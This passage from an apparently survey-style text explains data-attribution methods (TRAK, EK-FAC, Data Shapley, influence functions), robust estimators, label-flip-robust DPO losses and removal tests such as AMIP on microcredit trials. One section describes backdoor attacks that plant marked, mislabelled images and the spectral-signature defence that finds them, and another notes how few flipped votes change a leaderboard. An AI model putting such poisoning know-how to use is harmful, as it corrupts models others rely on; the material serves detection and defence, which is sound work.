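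This gradient has one entry per parameter, so TRAK multiplies it by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of k entries. The matrix to invert is then only k by k. Such random projections approximately preserve inner products, and *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) notes that they also preserve properties the logistic regression needs. TRAK then applies the leave-one-out formula and averages the results over several separately trained networks to reduce the effect of training randomness. Park and colleagues left out the correction for leverage because it made little difference to their results.

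*TRAK: Attributing Model Behavior at Scale* compares TRAK with datamodels, a method that trains thousands of networks on random subsets of the training data and fits a regression to predict each network's output from the examples in its subset. On an image task and a language task, TRAK could match the accuracy of datamodels while running 100 to 1,000 times faster.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) analysed the error from each step. The linear approximation and the random projection can both introduce large errors, so TRAK's exact ranking of examples can differ greatly from the true one. But an example with much more influence than another still gets a much larger score, so the scores are good enough to shortlist examples, though not to choose exactly which eleven points to remove. The main proofs assume fewer parameters than data points, which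 is not true of many neural networks.

### EK-FAC and low-rank gradients

Another approach keeps the curvature but assumes it has a simple structure. In a linear layer, the gradient of the weights is the outer product of two short vectors, the layer's input a and the gradient e at its output. For text, this gradient is a sum of one such product per token (a word or part of a word). K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates the layer's part of H by combining the average of aaᵀ with the average of eeᵀ. Inverting the combined matrix only requires inverting the two averages separately.

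For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full block of H would have about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, whereas the two averages together have 34 million. EK-FAC keeps the directions from K-FAC but remeasures the curvature along each one. Both methods leave out interactions between layers.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues used EK-FAC in 2023 to compute influence scores for language models. An overview by Jinesis AI Lab and EuroSafeAI reports that the largest model had 52 billion parameters. In the large models, the most influential training texts were related to the output in meaning, not just through shared keywords.

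Besides the curvature, the auditor needs a gradient for every training example, and low-rank methods make these gradients smaller. LoGra shortens a and e separately before combining them. If each is cut from 4,096 entries to 64, the gradient for the layer has 4,096 entries instead of 16.8 million. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) describes another method, LESS, which takes gradients only for low-rank adapters (LoRA). These are small matrices that developers add to a language model and train while leaving the original weights unchanged. LESS also replaces the inner product with the cosine of the angle between two gradients, so examples with very long gradients do not dominate the list. But the cosine ignores how strongly an example pulls on the model, which is half of what Cook's distance measures.

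### Data Shapley: averaging over many subsets

All these scores start from the full dataset, so they can miss the importance of an essential example that appears twice. Removing either copy changes nothing because the other remains. Garima and colleagues raised this objection to leave-one-out in general.

Data Shapley, introduced by Ghorbani and Zou in 2019, averages an example's contribution over all the subsets to which one could add it. Write U(S) for the validation accuracy of a model trained on subset S. The Shapley value of example z in a dataset of N examples is

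v(z) = (1/N) Σ [U(S ∪ {z}) − U(S)] / C(N − 1, |S|),

where the sum runs over every subset S that excludes z, and C(N − 1, |S|) is the number of such subsets with the same size as S. An equivalent procedure is to add the examples in random order, record how much accuracy changes when z arrives, and average over all orders. Suppose the data consist of two identical examples and accuracy rises from 0 to 1 as soon as the model has either. Leave-one-out gives each copy a value of 0. Data Shapley gives each ½, because each arrives first in half of the orders.

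The number of subsets doubles with every additional example, so researchers sample random orders instead, and even that requires a lot of training. In *Scalability vs. Utility*, Jia, Wu and colleagues (2019) found that sampling could handle up to about 1,000 examples with simple models. They therefore replaced the model with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image according to the most similar training images. For that classifier, an exact method computes all the Shapley values in little more time than it takes to sort the data. However, these values describe the nearest-neighbour classifier, not the network under audit.

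The substitute still worked well in their tests. With 10 per cent of the labels wrong in Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, it found the errors faster than leave-one-out or sampled Shapley values did. In another test, they trained a classifier on 1,000 images from one collection of handwritten digits and tested it on a different collection, where its accuracy was 31.7 per cent. After they removed every training image with a zero or negative value and retrained, accuracy rose to 47.0 per cent with the nearest-neighbour Shapley values but fell to 29.4 per cent with leave-one-out values.

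Data Shapley gives equal total weight to subsets of every size, including very small ones. This makes sense for estimating an example's general value, but a removal test concerns conclusions drawn from nearly all the data, so a high Shapley value does not imply that removing the example would change them.

### Checking scores against retraining

Planted errors make a convenient test because the researcher knows which labels are wrong. But the test measures how well a method finds errors, not whether its scores predict the effect of removing data. Checking by eye whether the top-ranked examples look relevant is an even weaker test. Park and colleagues call this subjective and unreliable, since two images can look alike even when one has little influence on the model's output for the other.

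"TRAK: Attributing Model Behavior at Scale" (2023) proposed a more direct test, the linear datamodeling score. The researcher draws random subsets of the training data, trains a network on each, and records its output on a test example. For each subset, the researcher also adds up the influence scores of its examples. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these sums and the recorded outputs. It is 1 if the sums rank the subsets in the same order as the outputs do, and about 0 if the sums are unrelated to the outputs. Between 100 and 500 trained networks are usually enough.

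Random subsets seldom leave out all the top-ranked examples, so a good score on this test does not guarantee an accurate prediction of what happens when an auditor removes them. The auditor can check this directly by retraining without the flagged examples and comparing the result with retraining after a random removal of the same size. Both need to be run with several random seeds because training results vary between runs.

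Influence functions did badly on several tests of this sort. Basu, Pope and Feizi reported in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021) that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. Accuracy also depended on the network's width, the penalty for large weights during training, and the test example. Park and colleagues found that influence functions poorly predicted the effects of retraining on standard image and language tasks, even though the same formula is accurate for linear models.

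Most methods estimate the effect of removing a group by adding up its members' scores, which adds the error already seen with the eleven votes. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) compared such sums with the results of actual retraining. The predicted and actual effects were strongly correlated across many kinds of groups, but the predicted sizes were often far off. The paper also showed that the correlation need not hold in general. So the scores may correctly identify the more important of two groups but still mispredict whether removing it would reverse a result.

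### What the formula estimates away from a minimum

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that critics had compared influence scores with the wrong target. Retraining from scratch can produce a quite different network, while the influence formula describes a small adjustment to the existing one.

The formula itself shows why. Suppose training stopped at parameters θ that are not a minimum. Now give training point n a little extra weight ε, and look for the change Δ in the parameters that minimises

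ε gₙᵀΔ + ½ ΔᵀGΔ + ½ λ‖Δ‖².

The first term is the change in the loss on point n, multiplied by its extra weight. The second penalizes changes to the network's outputs on the training data, where the matrix G translates changes in the parameters into changes in the outputs. The third penalizes moving far from θ. Setting the derivative to zero gives Δ = −ε(G + λI)⁻¹gₙ, which is the damped influence formula with G in place of H. Because the second term penalizes departures from the network's present outputs and not from the labels, the gradients of the other training points don't appear and need not add up to zero.

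Bae and colleagues found that practical influence estimates often matched an adjustment of this kind well, even where they matched leave-one-out retraining poorly. This explains why Koh and Liang, who continued training from the existing parameters, could find a correlation of 0.86 in a network that had not converged. Bae and colleagues argued that the adjustment is still useful for finding influential or mislabelled examples. This seems right for an auditor who wants a list of examples to inspect. The argument is less helpful to an auditor who plans to delete the examples and retrain, because under this interpretation the formula estimates the adjustment rather than the retrained network.

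### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests on language models disagree, partly because they involve different tasks. Kachler and colleagues cite Li and colleagues (2025), who found consistent problems with influence functions and attributed some of them to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian. They also cite Ivison and colleagues (2025), who got better results in large-scale training data selection by comparing the model's internal activations. But Jiao and colleagues (2025) found that influence methods consistently beat simpler ones at identifying toxic training examples and tracing factual claims to their sources. Retraining without the toxic examples also made the model less toxic, which a ranking alone could not have shown.

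Kachler and colleagues reran two of these tasks with a language model of a billion parameters. In one, the task was to find 66 toxic examples among 10,000 conversations. They scored each method's ranking by average precision, which is 1 if all the toxic examples come first and under 0.01 for a random order. LESS scored 0.659, a plain comparison of gradients 0.631, and keyword search 0.292. DataInf, which approximates the inverse Hessian, scored 0.152. In the other, the task was to find training texts that stated a particular fact, and DataInf found 47 per cent of the relevant texts in its first 50 results, against 50 per cent for LESS. A poor approximation to the inverse Hessian can evidently be worse than none, but one task is not enough to tell which approximations are poor.

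Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, investigated where the errors come from in methods that follow the training run. To measure an example's true effect, they repeated a run but left the example out of one update. The comparison therefore excludes most of the randomness that makes ordinary retraining so noisy. The method they studied estimates the effect on the final validation loss as

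η ∇ℓ(val)ᵀ [∏ₜ (I − ηₜHₜ)] g,

where g is the example's gradient at the update in question, η is the step size there, and ∇ℓ(val) is the gradient of the validation loss at the end of training. The product runs over all later updates, each of which shrinks or amplifies the change. TracIn leaves this product out. If H and η were constant and the example took part in every step, adding up its effects would give η[I + (I − ηH) + (I − ηH)² + …], which equals H⁻¹. The classical formula is therefore what the trajectory method approaches after long training near a single minimum.

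The largest error that Deng and colleagues could correct came from the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates. Earlier methods assumed plain gradient descent, but developers almost always train language models with AdamW. AdamW keeps running averages of the gradients and of their squares, so an example also affects later updates through those averages. Deng and colleagues derived a version of the formula that accounts for the averages and compared the rank correlations between estimated and true effects. The Alpaca data in the last two rows are instructions with example answers.

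| Network and training data | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, digits | 10⁻³ | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Small convolutional network, digits | 10⁻⁵ | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

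The AdamW formula is better in every row, but the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, matters about as much. A linear approximation is less accurate for large updates, and its errors accumulate over the rest of the run. For examples used near the end of training, the ranking within a single update was almost perfect at every learning rate tested. At the highest rate, the scores over the whole run were nearly useless for the small convolutional network, even though it is far smaller than GPT-2. Deng and colleagues also derived an estimate of the error for each example that requires no retraining. On small networks, the estimate's rank correlation with the actual error was between 0.83 and 0.89, so an auditor could use it to decide which scores to distrust. They tested no language model larger than Llama 3.2-1B.

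Computing the scores has become much more efficient. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that supports TracIn, EK-FAC and the AdamW formula, among other methods. For each layer, the library can store either the full gradient or the two sets of vectors that produce it, and it uses the more efficient form for each operation. For a text of 512 tokens and a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the vectors take up a quarter of the space of the full gradient. The library processed examples 3.2 times as fast on average as the fastest competing library and handled models of up to 110 billion parameters on four graphics processors. Each of those runs scored 512 texts of 512 tokens, about 262,000 tokens in total, whereas the largest models train on trillions.

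Kachler and colleagues avoid most of the gradient calculations by training a small text encoder to imitate them. They compute gradient scores for a sample of training texts and train the encoder to place texts close together when their gradients point in similar directions. Scoring a new text then takes one pass through the encoder. This was 35 times as fast as running LoGra on a target model of 4 billion parameters and 18 times as fast as running it on a smaller stand-in. On the toxicity task, the encoder scored 0.646, almost the same as LESS, and took about six minutes, including training, compared with 80 for LESS. Its performance drops considerably on kinds of text absent from its training data. It is also trained to reproduce gradient similarity rather than the measured effect of removing data, so an accurate encoder will reproduce any errors in the gradient scores.

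## Estimators that withstand corrupted data, 2018 to 2026

The robust estimators that began with Huber change the fitting rule. Many of the newer ones also produce a list of suspicious examples, without requiring the auditor to supply a test example or a quantity of interest. Huber's 1964 paper dealt with estimating a single number, the centre of a distribution. A neural network represents each image or text by many numbers, and its gradient can have millions of entries. With that many dimensions, the classical estimators either fail or take too long to compute.

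### What an adversary may change

Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, use a pessimistic model of corruption. An adversary inspects n examples drawn from the distribution of interest and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary examples. The analyst sees only the altered set. Huber's model is milder because its adversary adds bad examples without seeing the good ones and cannot delete any. A method that tolerates the worst choice of εn bad examples also tolerates εn bad examples from any other cause, such as typing errors.

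No estimator can undo the damage completely, even with unlimited data. Two normal distributions whose means differ by about ε standard deviations can look identical once an adversary has altered a share ε of each. Rankings have a similar limit. In the tally of 505 votes to 495, if up to 1 per cent of the votes may be false, somebody could have switched six votes from B to A, turning an honest 501 to 499 win for B into a loss. No analysis of the 1,000 recorded votes alone can rule this out. Robust estimation can keep the error close to the unavoidable minimum, but it can't identify the winner when the margin is smaller than that minimum.

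The minimum error also depends on what the analyst can assume about the clean data. For a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, it is proportional to ε. If the analyst knows only that the variance is at most 1, it is proportional to √ε, because the adversary can hide changes among rare extreme values. With 1 per cent corruption, ε is 0.01 and √ε is 0.1.

### Why checking one coordinate at a time fails

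Suppose each example is a list of 10,000 independent numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A typical example then lies about √10,000 = 100 from the centre. An adversary replaces 1 per cent of the examples with copies of a list in which every number is 1. Each number is only one standard deviation above average, and the list lies exactly 100 from the centre, so neither is unusual. But the replacements shift the mean by about 0.01 in every coordinate, a total distance of about 0.01 × 100 = 1.

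Taking the median of each coordinate gives a slightly larger error. Each median moves by about 0.0127, and over 10,000 coordinates those shifts together move the estimate by a distance of 1.27. In general, according to Diakonikolas and Kane, the error of the coordinate-wise median can grow like ε√p, where p is the number of coordinates, whereas the best possible error doesn't grow with p. The Tukey median, which combines information from every direction, achieves the best rate, but computing it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly for large p.

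The corrupted examples do leave a trace. In the direction from the centre towards them, the clean examples have a variance of 1. The corrupted ones lie 100 away and raise the overall variance to about 100. The adversary can't avoid this. To move the mean by δ, a share ε of the examples must lie on average δ/ε away in the direction of the shift, so they contribute at least

ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

to the variance in that direction. With δ = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is 100. If the adversary instead scattered the same number of examples in random directions, no direction would show such a large variance, but their effects on the mean would mostly cancel. An estimator therefore has to detect only the corrupted examples that pull together, and can leave the rest in.

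In *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues developed a fast algorithm, called a filter, for estimating the mean of corrupted data. It finds the direction in which the data vary most. If the variance there is no larger than clean data should show, the ordinary mean must be close to the true one, and the algorithm returns it. Otherwise, it removes examples that lie far out in that direction and starts again.

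In the earlier example of five readings, the bad values went undetected because they inflated the standard deviation. The filter treats such inflation as a warning sign, but the analyst must know roughly how much clean data vary to recognise it.

### Spectral signatures: finding planted images

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used the same idea to find manipulated training images. In a backdoor attack, somebody adds images that carry a small mark, such as one coloured pixel, and gives them all the same wrong label. The trained network classifies ordinary images correctly but assigns the attacker's label to almost any image with the mark. The defence has six steps:

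1. Train the network on all the data, including any bad images.
2. For each class, run its images through the network and record the values at a late layer, which form each image's representation.
3. Subtract the class average from each representation.
4. Find the top singular direction, the one in which the centred representations vary most.
5. Score each image by the square of its distance from the average along that direction.
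6. Remove the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as the attacker could have added, and retrain from random weights.

Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 marked images to one class, 5 or 10 per cent of its original size. In their 16 main runs, the networks gave the attacker's label to between 74.2 and 99.9 per cent of marked test images. After one round of removal and retraining, the rate was never more than 0.8 percentage points above that of a network trained on clean data. Removal caught every planted image in nine runs. In the worst run, it missed 57 of 250, but the attack's success rate still fell from 74.2 to 2.0 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent for a clean network.

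The auditor doesn't know which class the attacker chose, so the algorithm removes images from all ten. It discards 3,750 images, most of them good, to remove 250 planted ones. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 92 to 93 per cent, but it might suffer more on a dataset with fewer examples to spare.

The method fails on raw pixels because ordinary photographs vary too much. Training amplifies the mark, which reliably predicts the label. When Tran and colleagues added marked cars to the cat class, the average representation, whose length was 89.4, moved by only 7.3. But the largest singular value, which measures the spread in the top direction, rose from 1,017 to 1,884.

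Tran and colleagues prove that the two groups are separable if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6s²/ε, where s² is an upper limit on the variance within each group. The averages meet this condition if they are 11 standard deviations apart at ε = 5 per cent, or 24 apart at 1 per cent. Groups with closer averages may still be separable, but the condition suggests that smaller attacks are harder to detect. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) applied the method to a different attack and specified which class to search. Even so, a threshold meant to flag 135 of 800 images caught none of the 100 planted ones for most pairs of classes, apparently because their representations were too similar to those of clean images.

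A 2018 NeurIPS review objected that Tran and colleagues had not tested whether clean but unusual images would trick their algorithm. They did test it on a more varied class, made by merging cats and dogs into "pets", and the removal step still caught almost all the planted images. But cats and dogs are both large groups, so the test provides little evidence about how the algorithm would treat a small group of unusual but clean examples, such as the four children in Koh and Liang's hospital data.

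### Sever: the same test on gradients

In *Sever*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) extended the filter to almost any model that learns by minimising a loss. Corrupted examples can distort the fit only if their gradients are large and point in similar directions. Sever fits the model as usual, computes the gradient of each example's loss at the fitted parameters, and subtracts the average gradient. It then finds the top singular direction of these centred gradients, scores each example by its centred gradient's squared length along that direction, removes high-scoring examples and refits. It repeats these steps until the remaining gradients vary no more than clean ones should.

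In the version with a mathematical guarantee, the algorithm draws a random cut-off between zero and the largest score, so an example's chance of removal is proportional to its score. When the variance is far too large, the corrupted examples account for most of the total score, so on average the algorithm removes more corrupted examples than good ones. In the experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues instead removed a fixed share of examples in each round.

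The guarantee requires the clean gradients to have a variance of at most s² in every direction, at every parameter setting. Sever then finds, with probability at least 9/10, parameters at which the true average gradient is at most about s√ε, regardless of the number of parameters. A small gradient doesn't ensure a good fit for a neural network. For linear regression, the guarantee needs a number of examples proportional to p⁵/ε², where p is the number of inputs. With 500 inputs, p⁵ is about 3 × 10¹³, but the experiment with that many inputs used 5,000 training examples. The theory explains why Sever could work, but the evidence that it works in practice comes from the experiments.

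One experiment tested Sever on the Enron spam data with a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss is zero for examples it classifies correctly by a safe margin. The other predicted how strongly drug candidates act on a protein. In both, the researchers planted outliers designed to evade ordinary detectors and compared Sever with six alternatives, including no removal.

| Task and measure | Corrupted share | Clean data | Sever | Alternatives |
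|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, share of emails misclassified | 1% | 3% | 7.3% | 13.4–20.5% |
| Drug design, mean squared error | 10% | 1.23 | 1.42 | 1.51–2.33 |

Several of the alternatives removed the examples with the largest losses, the largest gradients or the most unusual inputs. Most did worse than removing nothing, because they discarded mostly good data, which gave the outliers more weight. The outliers had ordinary losses because they had already pulled the model towards themselves, as a high-leverage point does in a regression, so Huber-style clipping of large losses would not have helped much either.

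With 3 per cent of the spam data corrupted, Sever's error rose to 13.5 per cent in the worst case. Six of the 48 attacks caused errors well above 7 per cent. In those attacks, the first fit classified some of the planted emails correctly, so their gradients were zero and Sever could not detect them. After Sever removed other outliers and refitted, the model misclassified these emails and their scores rose, which is another instance of masking. A third round of removal reduced the error to at most 7.4 per cent in all six cases.

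These results somewhat overstate how well the method would work in an audit. The researchers used clean data to tune the model's regularization, the penalty on large coefficients, and they based the share of examples to remove on the share they had planted. An auditor has neither a clean dataset to tune on nor the true share of corrupted examples. Diakonikolas and colleagues also acknowledge that clean data often vary strongly in a few directions, and corrupted examples that pull in one of those directions may not stand out.

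Tran and colleagues found that robust optimization methods of this kind did not reliably detect their backdoors. This is probably because a network with a backdoor fits the planted images well, so those images produce small gradients even though their representations are unusual.

### Outlier scores and influence scores

Sever's score and the influence score both measure an example's gradient along some direction. The influence score, −∇φᵀH⁻¹gₙ, takes its direction from the quantity of interest φ, while Sever uses the direction in which the gradients vary most. Sever therefore needs no trusted validation set, but an auditor can't tell from a high score which conclusion the example affects, or whether it affects any that the auditor cares about.

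Backdoors show the advantage of this. Tran and colleagues point out that influence functions don't apply directly to them, because a backdoor hardly changes the test loss on ordinary images. An auditor who knew the mark could use the loss on marked images as the quantity of interest, but finding the mark is hard.

A filter can miss votes that together decide a ranking if none of them is an outlier, as the vote tally shows. At the fitted gap, the gradient is −0.495 for each of A's 505 votes and 0.505 for each of B's 495. The squared gradients are 0.245 and 0.255, so neither group stands out, and the average of about 0.25 is what an even contest should produce. A filter with a sensible threshold therefore removes nothing, even though removing eleven of A's votes would reverse the ranking.

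### Losses that allow for flipped labels

A preference label has only two values, so the simplest way to corrupt it is to flip it. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) assume that each label flips at random with the same known probability ε < 1/2. Such noise is much milder than corruption by an adversary who chooses which records to alter.

Write L(d) = −log σ(d) for the ordinary DPO loss, where d is how far the fit puts the recorded winner ahead. L(−d) is then the loss if the label were reversed. The most direct way to allow for flips is to write down the probability of the recorded label, flips included, and minimise

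−log[(1 − ε)σ(d) + εσ(−d)].

A *conservative* loss, which practitioners had already tried, is (1 − ε)L(d) + εL(−d). It treats every label as slightly uncertain. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues propose instead

[(1 − ε)L(d) − εL(−d)] / (1 − 2ε).

The minus sign makes this loss unbiased, meaning that its average over random flips equals the loss on the clean label. Suppose d is 2 for the correct label and ε is 0.1. The clean loss is then 0.127. The new loss is −0.123 if the label was recorded correctly and 2.377 if it was flipped. Its average is 0.9 × (−0.123) + 0.1 × 2.377 = 0.127, the same as the clean loss.

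The losses differ in how strongly each record pulls on the fit. The following table compares them at ε = 0.1. The last column gives the share that each loss would recover from unlimited data if 90 per cent of people prefer one response but, after the flips, only 82 per cent of the labels favour it.

| Loss | Pull when the fit gives the recorded winner 99% | 50% | 1% | Share recovered (truth: 90%) |
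|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.010 | 0.500 | 0.990 | 82% |
| Probability with flips | 0.009 | 0.400 | 0.073 | 90% |
| Conservative | −0.090 | 0.400 | 0.890 | 76% |
| Unbiased | 0.135 | 0.625 | 1.115 | 90% |

The unbiased loss adds the same amount, ε/(1 − 2ε), to the pull of every record, so it does not reduce the pull of suspicious ones. Correct labels outnumber flipped ones, so the added pulls offset the effect of the flips on average. This corrects the fit without identifying which labels are wrong. The loss on one pair has no lower limit, so a network flexible enough to fit each pair separately can keep lowering it by increasing d.

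Only the loss based on the recorded label's probability, allowing for flips, gives much less weight to a record that contradicts the fitted model. It also helps identify labels that were probably flipped. With a flip rate of 10 per cent, if the model gives the recorded winner a 1 per cent chance, the probability that the label was flipped is 0.1 × 0.99 / 0.108, or about 92 per cent. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues set this loss aside because its average over flips differs from the clean loss, although it also recovers the right preference with enough data. In practice, a badly fitted model will treat correct labels as flips and learn little from them.

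For the unbiased loss, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the estimation error is at most proportional to √(p/n) / (1 − 2ε), for p parameters, n pairs and a flip rate of ε. When 10 per cent of labels are flipped, the bound grows by a factor of 1.25, so matching the bound for clean labels takes about 1.6 times as many pairs. At 40 per cent, it takes 25 times as many. The proof covers models in which only the last layer is trained. In tests on film reviews and on Anthropic's preference data, ordinary DPO performed worse at high flip rates, and the unbiased loss held up better than both it and the conservative loss.

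In practice nobody knows the flip rate, so the researchers choose it by cross-validation, trying several values and checking each on held-out data. Assuming that flips are random is also optimistic. If labellers consistently favour longer answers, their errors are all in the same direction, and more data will not average them out.

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) likewise finds that DPO copes fairly well with noise in individual examples but poorly with flipped pairs. It proposes reweighting the pairs during training, with an extra parameter to control the weights. The default value worked well in its experiments, but the best value may depend on the data and the task.

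### Corrupted pairs and robust rankings

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) returns to the stronger corruption model, in which a share ε of the preference pairs is corrupt. The corruption can reverse a label or alter the description of the behaviour that the labeller compared. The method first learns a reward model and a confidence set, which is the range of reward models that the corrupted data cannot rule out. It then chooses the policy (the rule by which a system acts) with the highest worst-case reward across that set. Suppose one policy has an estimated reward of 3, give or take 2.5, and another has 2, give or take 0.5. The method picks the second, because its worst-case reward is 1.5 and the first policy's is 0.5.

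This limits the harm from corrupted pairs without having to find them. However, the chosen policy may avoid good behaviour for which the data provide little evidence, and the guarantees depend on how well the data cover the possible behaviours. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends the problem to several agents, each with its own reward.

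For rankings, *CURATRON* (2024) uses the Bradley–Terry model to recover from corrupted comparisons. Bradley–Terry sets the log-odds that i beats j to θᵢ − θⱼ, so the log-odds for A against C must equal those for A against B plus those for B against C. A corrupted entry breaks this rule. Three models are too few to show which entry is wrong, but with a fourth, D, a single bad entry for A against C can be identified because it breaks the rule in both ABC and ACD, and A against C is the only pair those groups share.

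*CURATRON* tests recovery on synthetic data in which a few entries shift by between 5 and 10 in log-odds. A shift of just 5 turns an even match into one that the favourite wins 99.3 per cent of the time. Such a shift represents a pair of models whose whole record is badly wrong. A few false votes among thousands would change the log-odds far less, and sampling noise could easily hide them.

Another approach is trimmed fitting, in which the analyst fits the scores, drops the votes with the highest loss and refits. This biases a Bradley–Terry ranking because upsets are a normal part of the data. If A beats B in 900 of 1,000 votes, the votes with the highest loss are B's 100 wins. Dropping 50 of them raises A's win rate from 90 to 94.7 per cent, even if every vote was honest. In the tally of 505 to 495, trimming would also remove B's votes first, and dropping ten would widen A's lead from 10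 votes to 20.

Clipping the residuals would achieve little, since a vote's pull on the fit can never exceed 1 anyway. Sever's guarantee for logistic losses doesn't apply either, because it requires that not too many inputs lie near any one hyperplane, a flat surface that divides the input space in two. On a leaderboard with 100 models, every vote that doesn't involve a given model has a zero in that model's position, so nearly all the votes lie on the same hyperplane.

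The votes that decide a close ranking can look ordinary. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that flipping 3 of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes was enough to change the leader.

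## Finding the few data points that decide a result, 2020 to 2026

A removal test starts from a conclusion instead of looking for unusual data, so it can find ordinary votes that a filter misses. Broderick and colleagues proposed a general removal test in 2020, mainly for economists whose findings guide public policy. The figures below come from the paper's November 2021 revision. UNSW, the Australian university where co-author Meager works, lists the paper as a preprint.

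### From a conclusion to a list of points

The analyst chooses a fraction α of the data, say 1 per cent, and a quantity of interest φ, defined so that an increase in φ counts against the conclusion. The Maximum Influence Perturbation is the largest increase in φ that removing at most αN of the N data points can cause. The *signal*, Δ, is the increase needed to overturn the conclusion. If the Maximum Influence Perturbation is smaller than Δ, the conclusion is removal-robust at α.

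The right φ depends on what counts as overturning the conclusion. Suppose a regression gives a positive coefficient θ̂ with standard error s. The analyst calls it significant if the lower end of its 95 per cent confidence interval, θ̂ − 1.96s, is above zero. The last column of the table gives the signal when θ̂ is 3 and s is 1.

| Change in the conclusion | φ | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| The coefficient turns negative | −θ | 3 |
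| The coefficient loses its significance | −(θ − 1.96s) | 1.04 |
| The coefficient turns significantly negative | −(θ + 1.96s) | 4.96 |

Removing data changes both the coefficient and its standard error, so the influence scores for the last two rows have to include both effects.

Since trying every subset is impractical, Broderick and colleagues compute the influence score ψₙ of each point on φ. Removing point n changes φ by about −ψₙ, so the points to remove are those with the most negative scores. If ψ₍₁₎ is the most negative score, ψ₍₂₎ the next, and so on, then

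AMIP = −(ψ₍₁₎ + ψ₍₂₎ + … + ψ₍αN₎),

where the sum leaves out any score that is not negative. AMIP stands for Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation. If it exceeds Δ, the analyst removes the listed points and refits. To estimate the smallest fraction that would overturn the conclusion, the analyst goes down the sorted list until the running total passes Δ.

In the tally of 505 votes to 495, AMIP is 0.0198 at α = 1 per cent, just below the signal of 0.0200. At α = 1.1 per cent it is 0.0218, which is above the signal.

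The change measured by refitting without the selected points is a lower bound on the Maximum Influence Perturbation, however large the approximation error. Broderick and colleagues also prove that, for small α, this error is at most proportional to α, while their bound on the change itself is proportional to √α, which is much larger. The constants in the proof are too loose to give a usable margin of error. In a simulated regression with 5,000 points, the approximation was very good for removals below 2.5 per cent. In some datasets, however, the sorted list misses the most damaging set.

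### Fifteen households in Mexico

Broderick and colleagues applied AMIP to seven randomized trials of microcredit, which provides small loans to poor households, often to start or expand a business. Each trial was in a different country. For each one, they compared the average business profit of households with better access to loans with that of households without it.

The largest of the microcredit trials covered more than 16,500 households in Mexico. Better access to microcredit appeared to lower profit by $4.55 every two weeks, adjusted for local prices, but the standard error was $5.88, so the trial detected no effect. Broderick and colleagues note that a policymaker might take this as a reason to stop investing in microcredit.

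A single household determined the sign of the estimate. Removing it and refitting raised the estimate from −4.55 dollars to 0.40, matching the 4.95-dollar increase that the influence formula predicted, and cut the standard error from 5.88 to 3.19. If the two groups were equal in size, that household's recorded profit differed from its group's average by about 41,000 dollars. The household either had better access and reported an enormous loss, or did not have it and reported an enormous gain.

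Removing 15 households, fewer than one in a thousand, changed the estimate to a significant gain of 7.03 dollars, with a standard error of 2.55. Removing 14 others instead produced a significant loss of 10.96 dollars.

None of the seven original estimates was significant. In every trial, removing less than 1 per cent of the households either changed the sign or made the estimate significant. In Ethiopia, removing one of about 3,100 households changed the sign. In Mongolia, the smallest trial, changing the sign with AMIP took the removal of 16 of about 960 households. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, reanalysed the trials with an exact search, which is possible for a regression with one coefficient of interest. They report that removing 15 households is enough to change the sign in any of the seven.

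Other results were much less sensitive to removing data. Progresa, a Mexican programme, gave cash to poor households in randomly chosen villages. In the last period studied, it raised their consumption index by 33.86, with a standard error of 4.47. Changing the sign of this effect required removing 697 of about 10,500 households, or 6.6 per cent, and making it non-significant required removing 435.

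The same study found that consumption also rose among households in those villages that were not poor enough to receive the cash. Removing three of about 4,300 such households made this effect non-significant. The original researchers had already dropped this group's highest-consuming households, so trimming outliers had not made the result robust.

### Noise and shape

Broderick and colleagues explain these differences by splitting AMIP into two factors. They define the *noise* as

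σψ = √[ (1/N) Σ (Nψₙ)² ],

the typical size of an influence score after multiplying by N. The *shape*, Tα, is the sum of the αN most negative scores, with the sign reversed, divided by the noise. By definition, then,

AMIP = σψ × Tα,

and AMIP is large enough to overturn the conclusion when

Δ / σψ ≤ Tα.

The left side is the signal-to-noise ratio. The noise also determines the standard error, which is approximately σψ/√N. For a change of sign, the ratio is therefore the number of standard errors between the estimate and zero, divided by √N.

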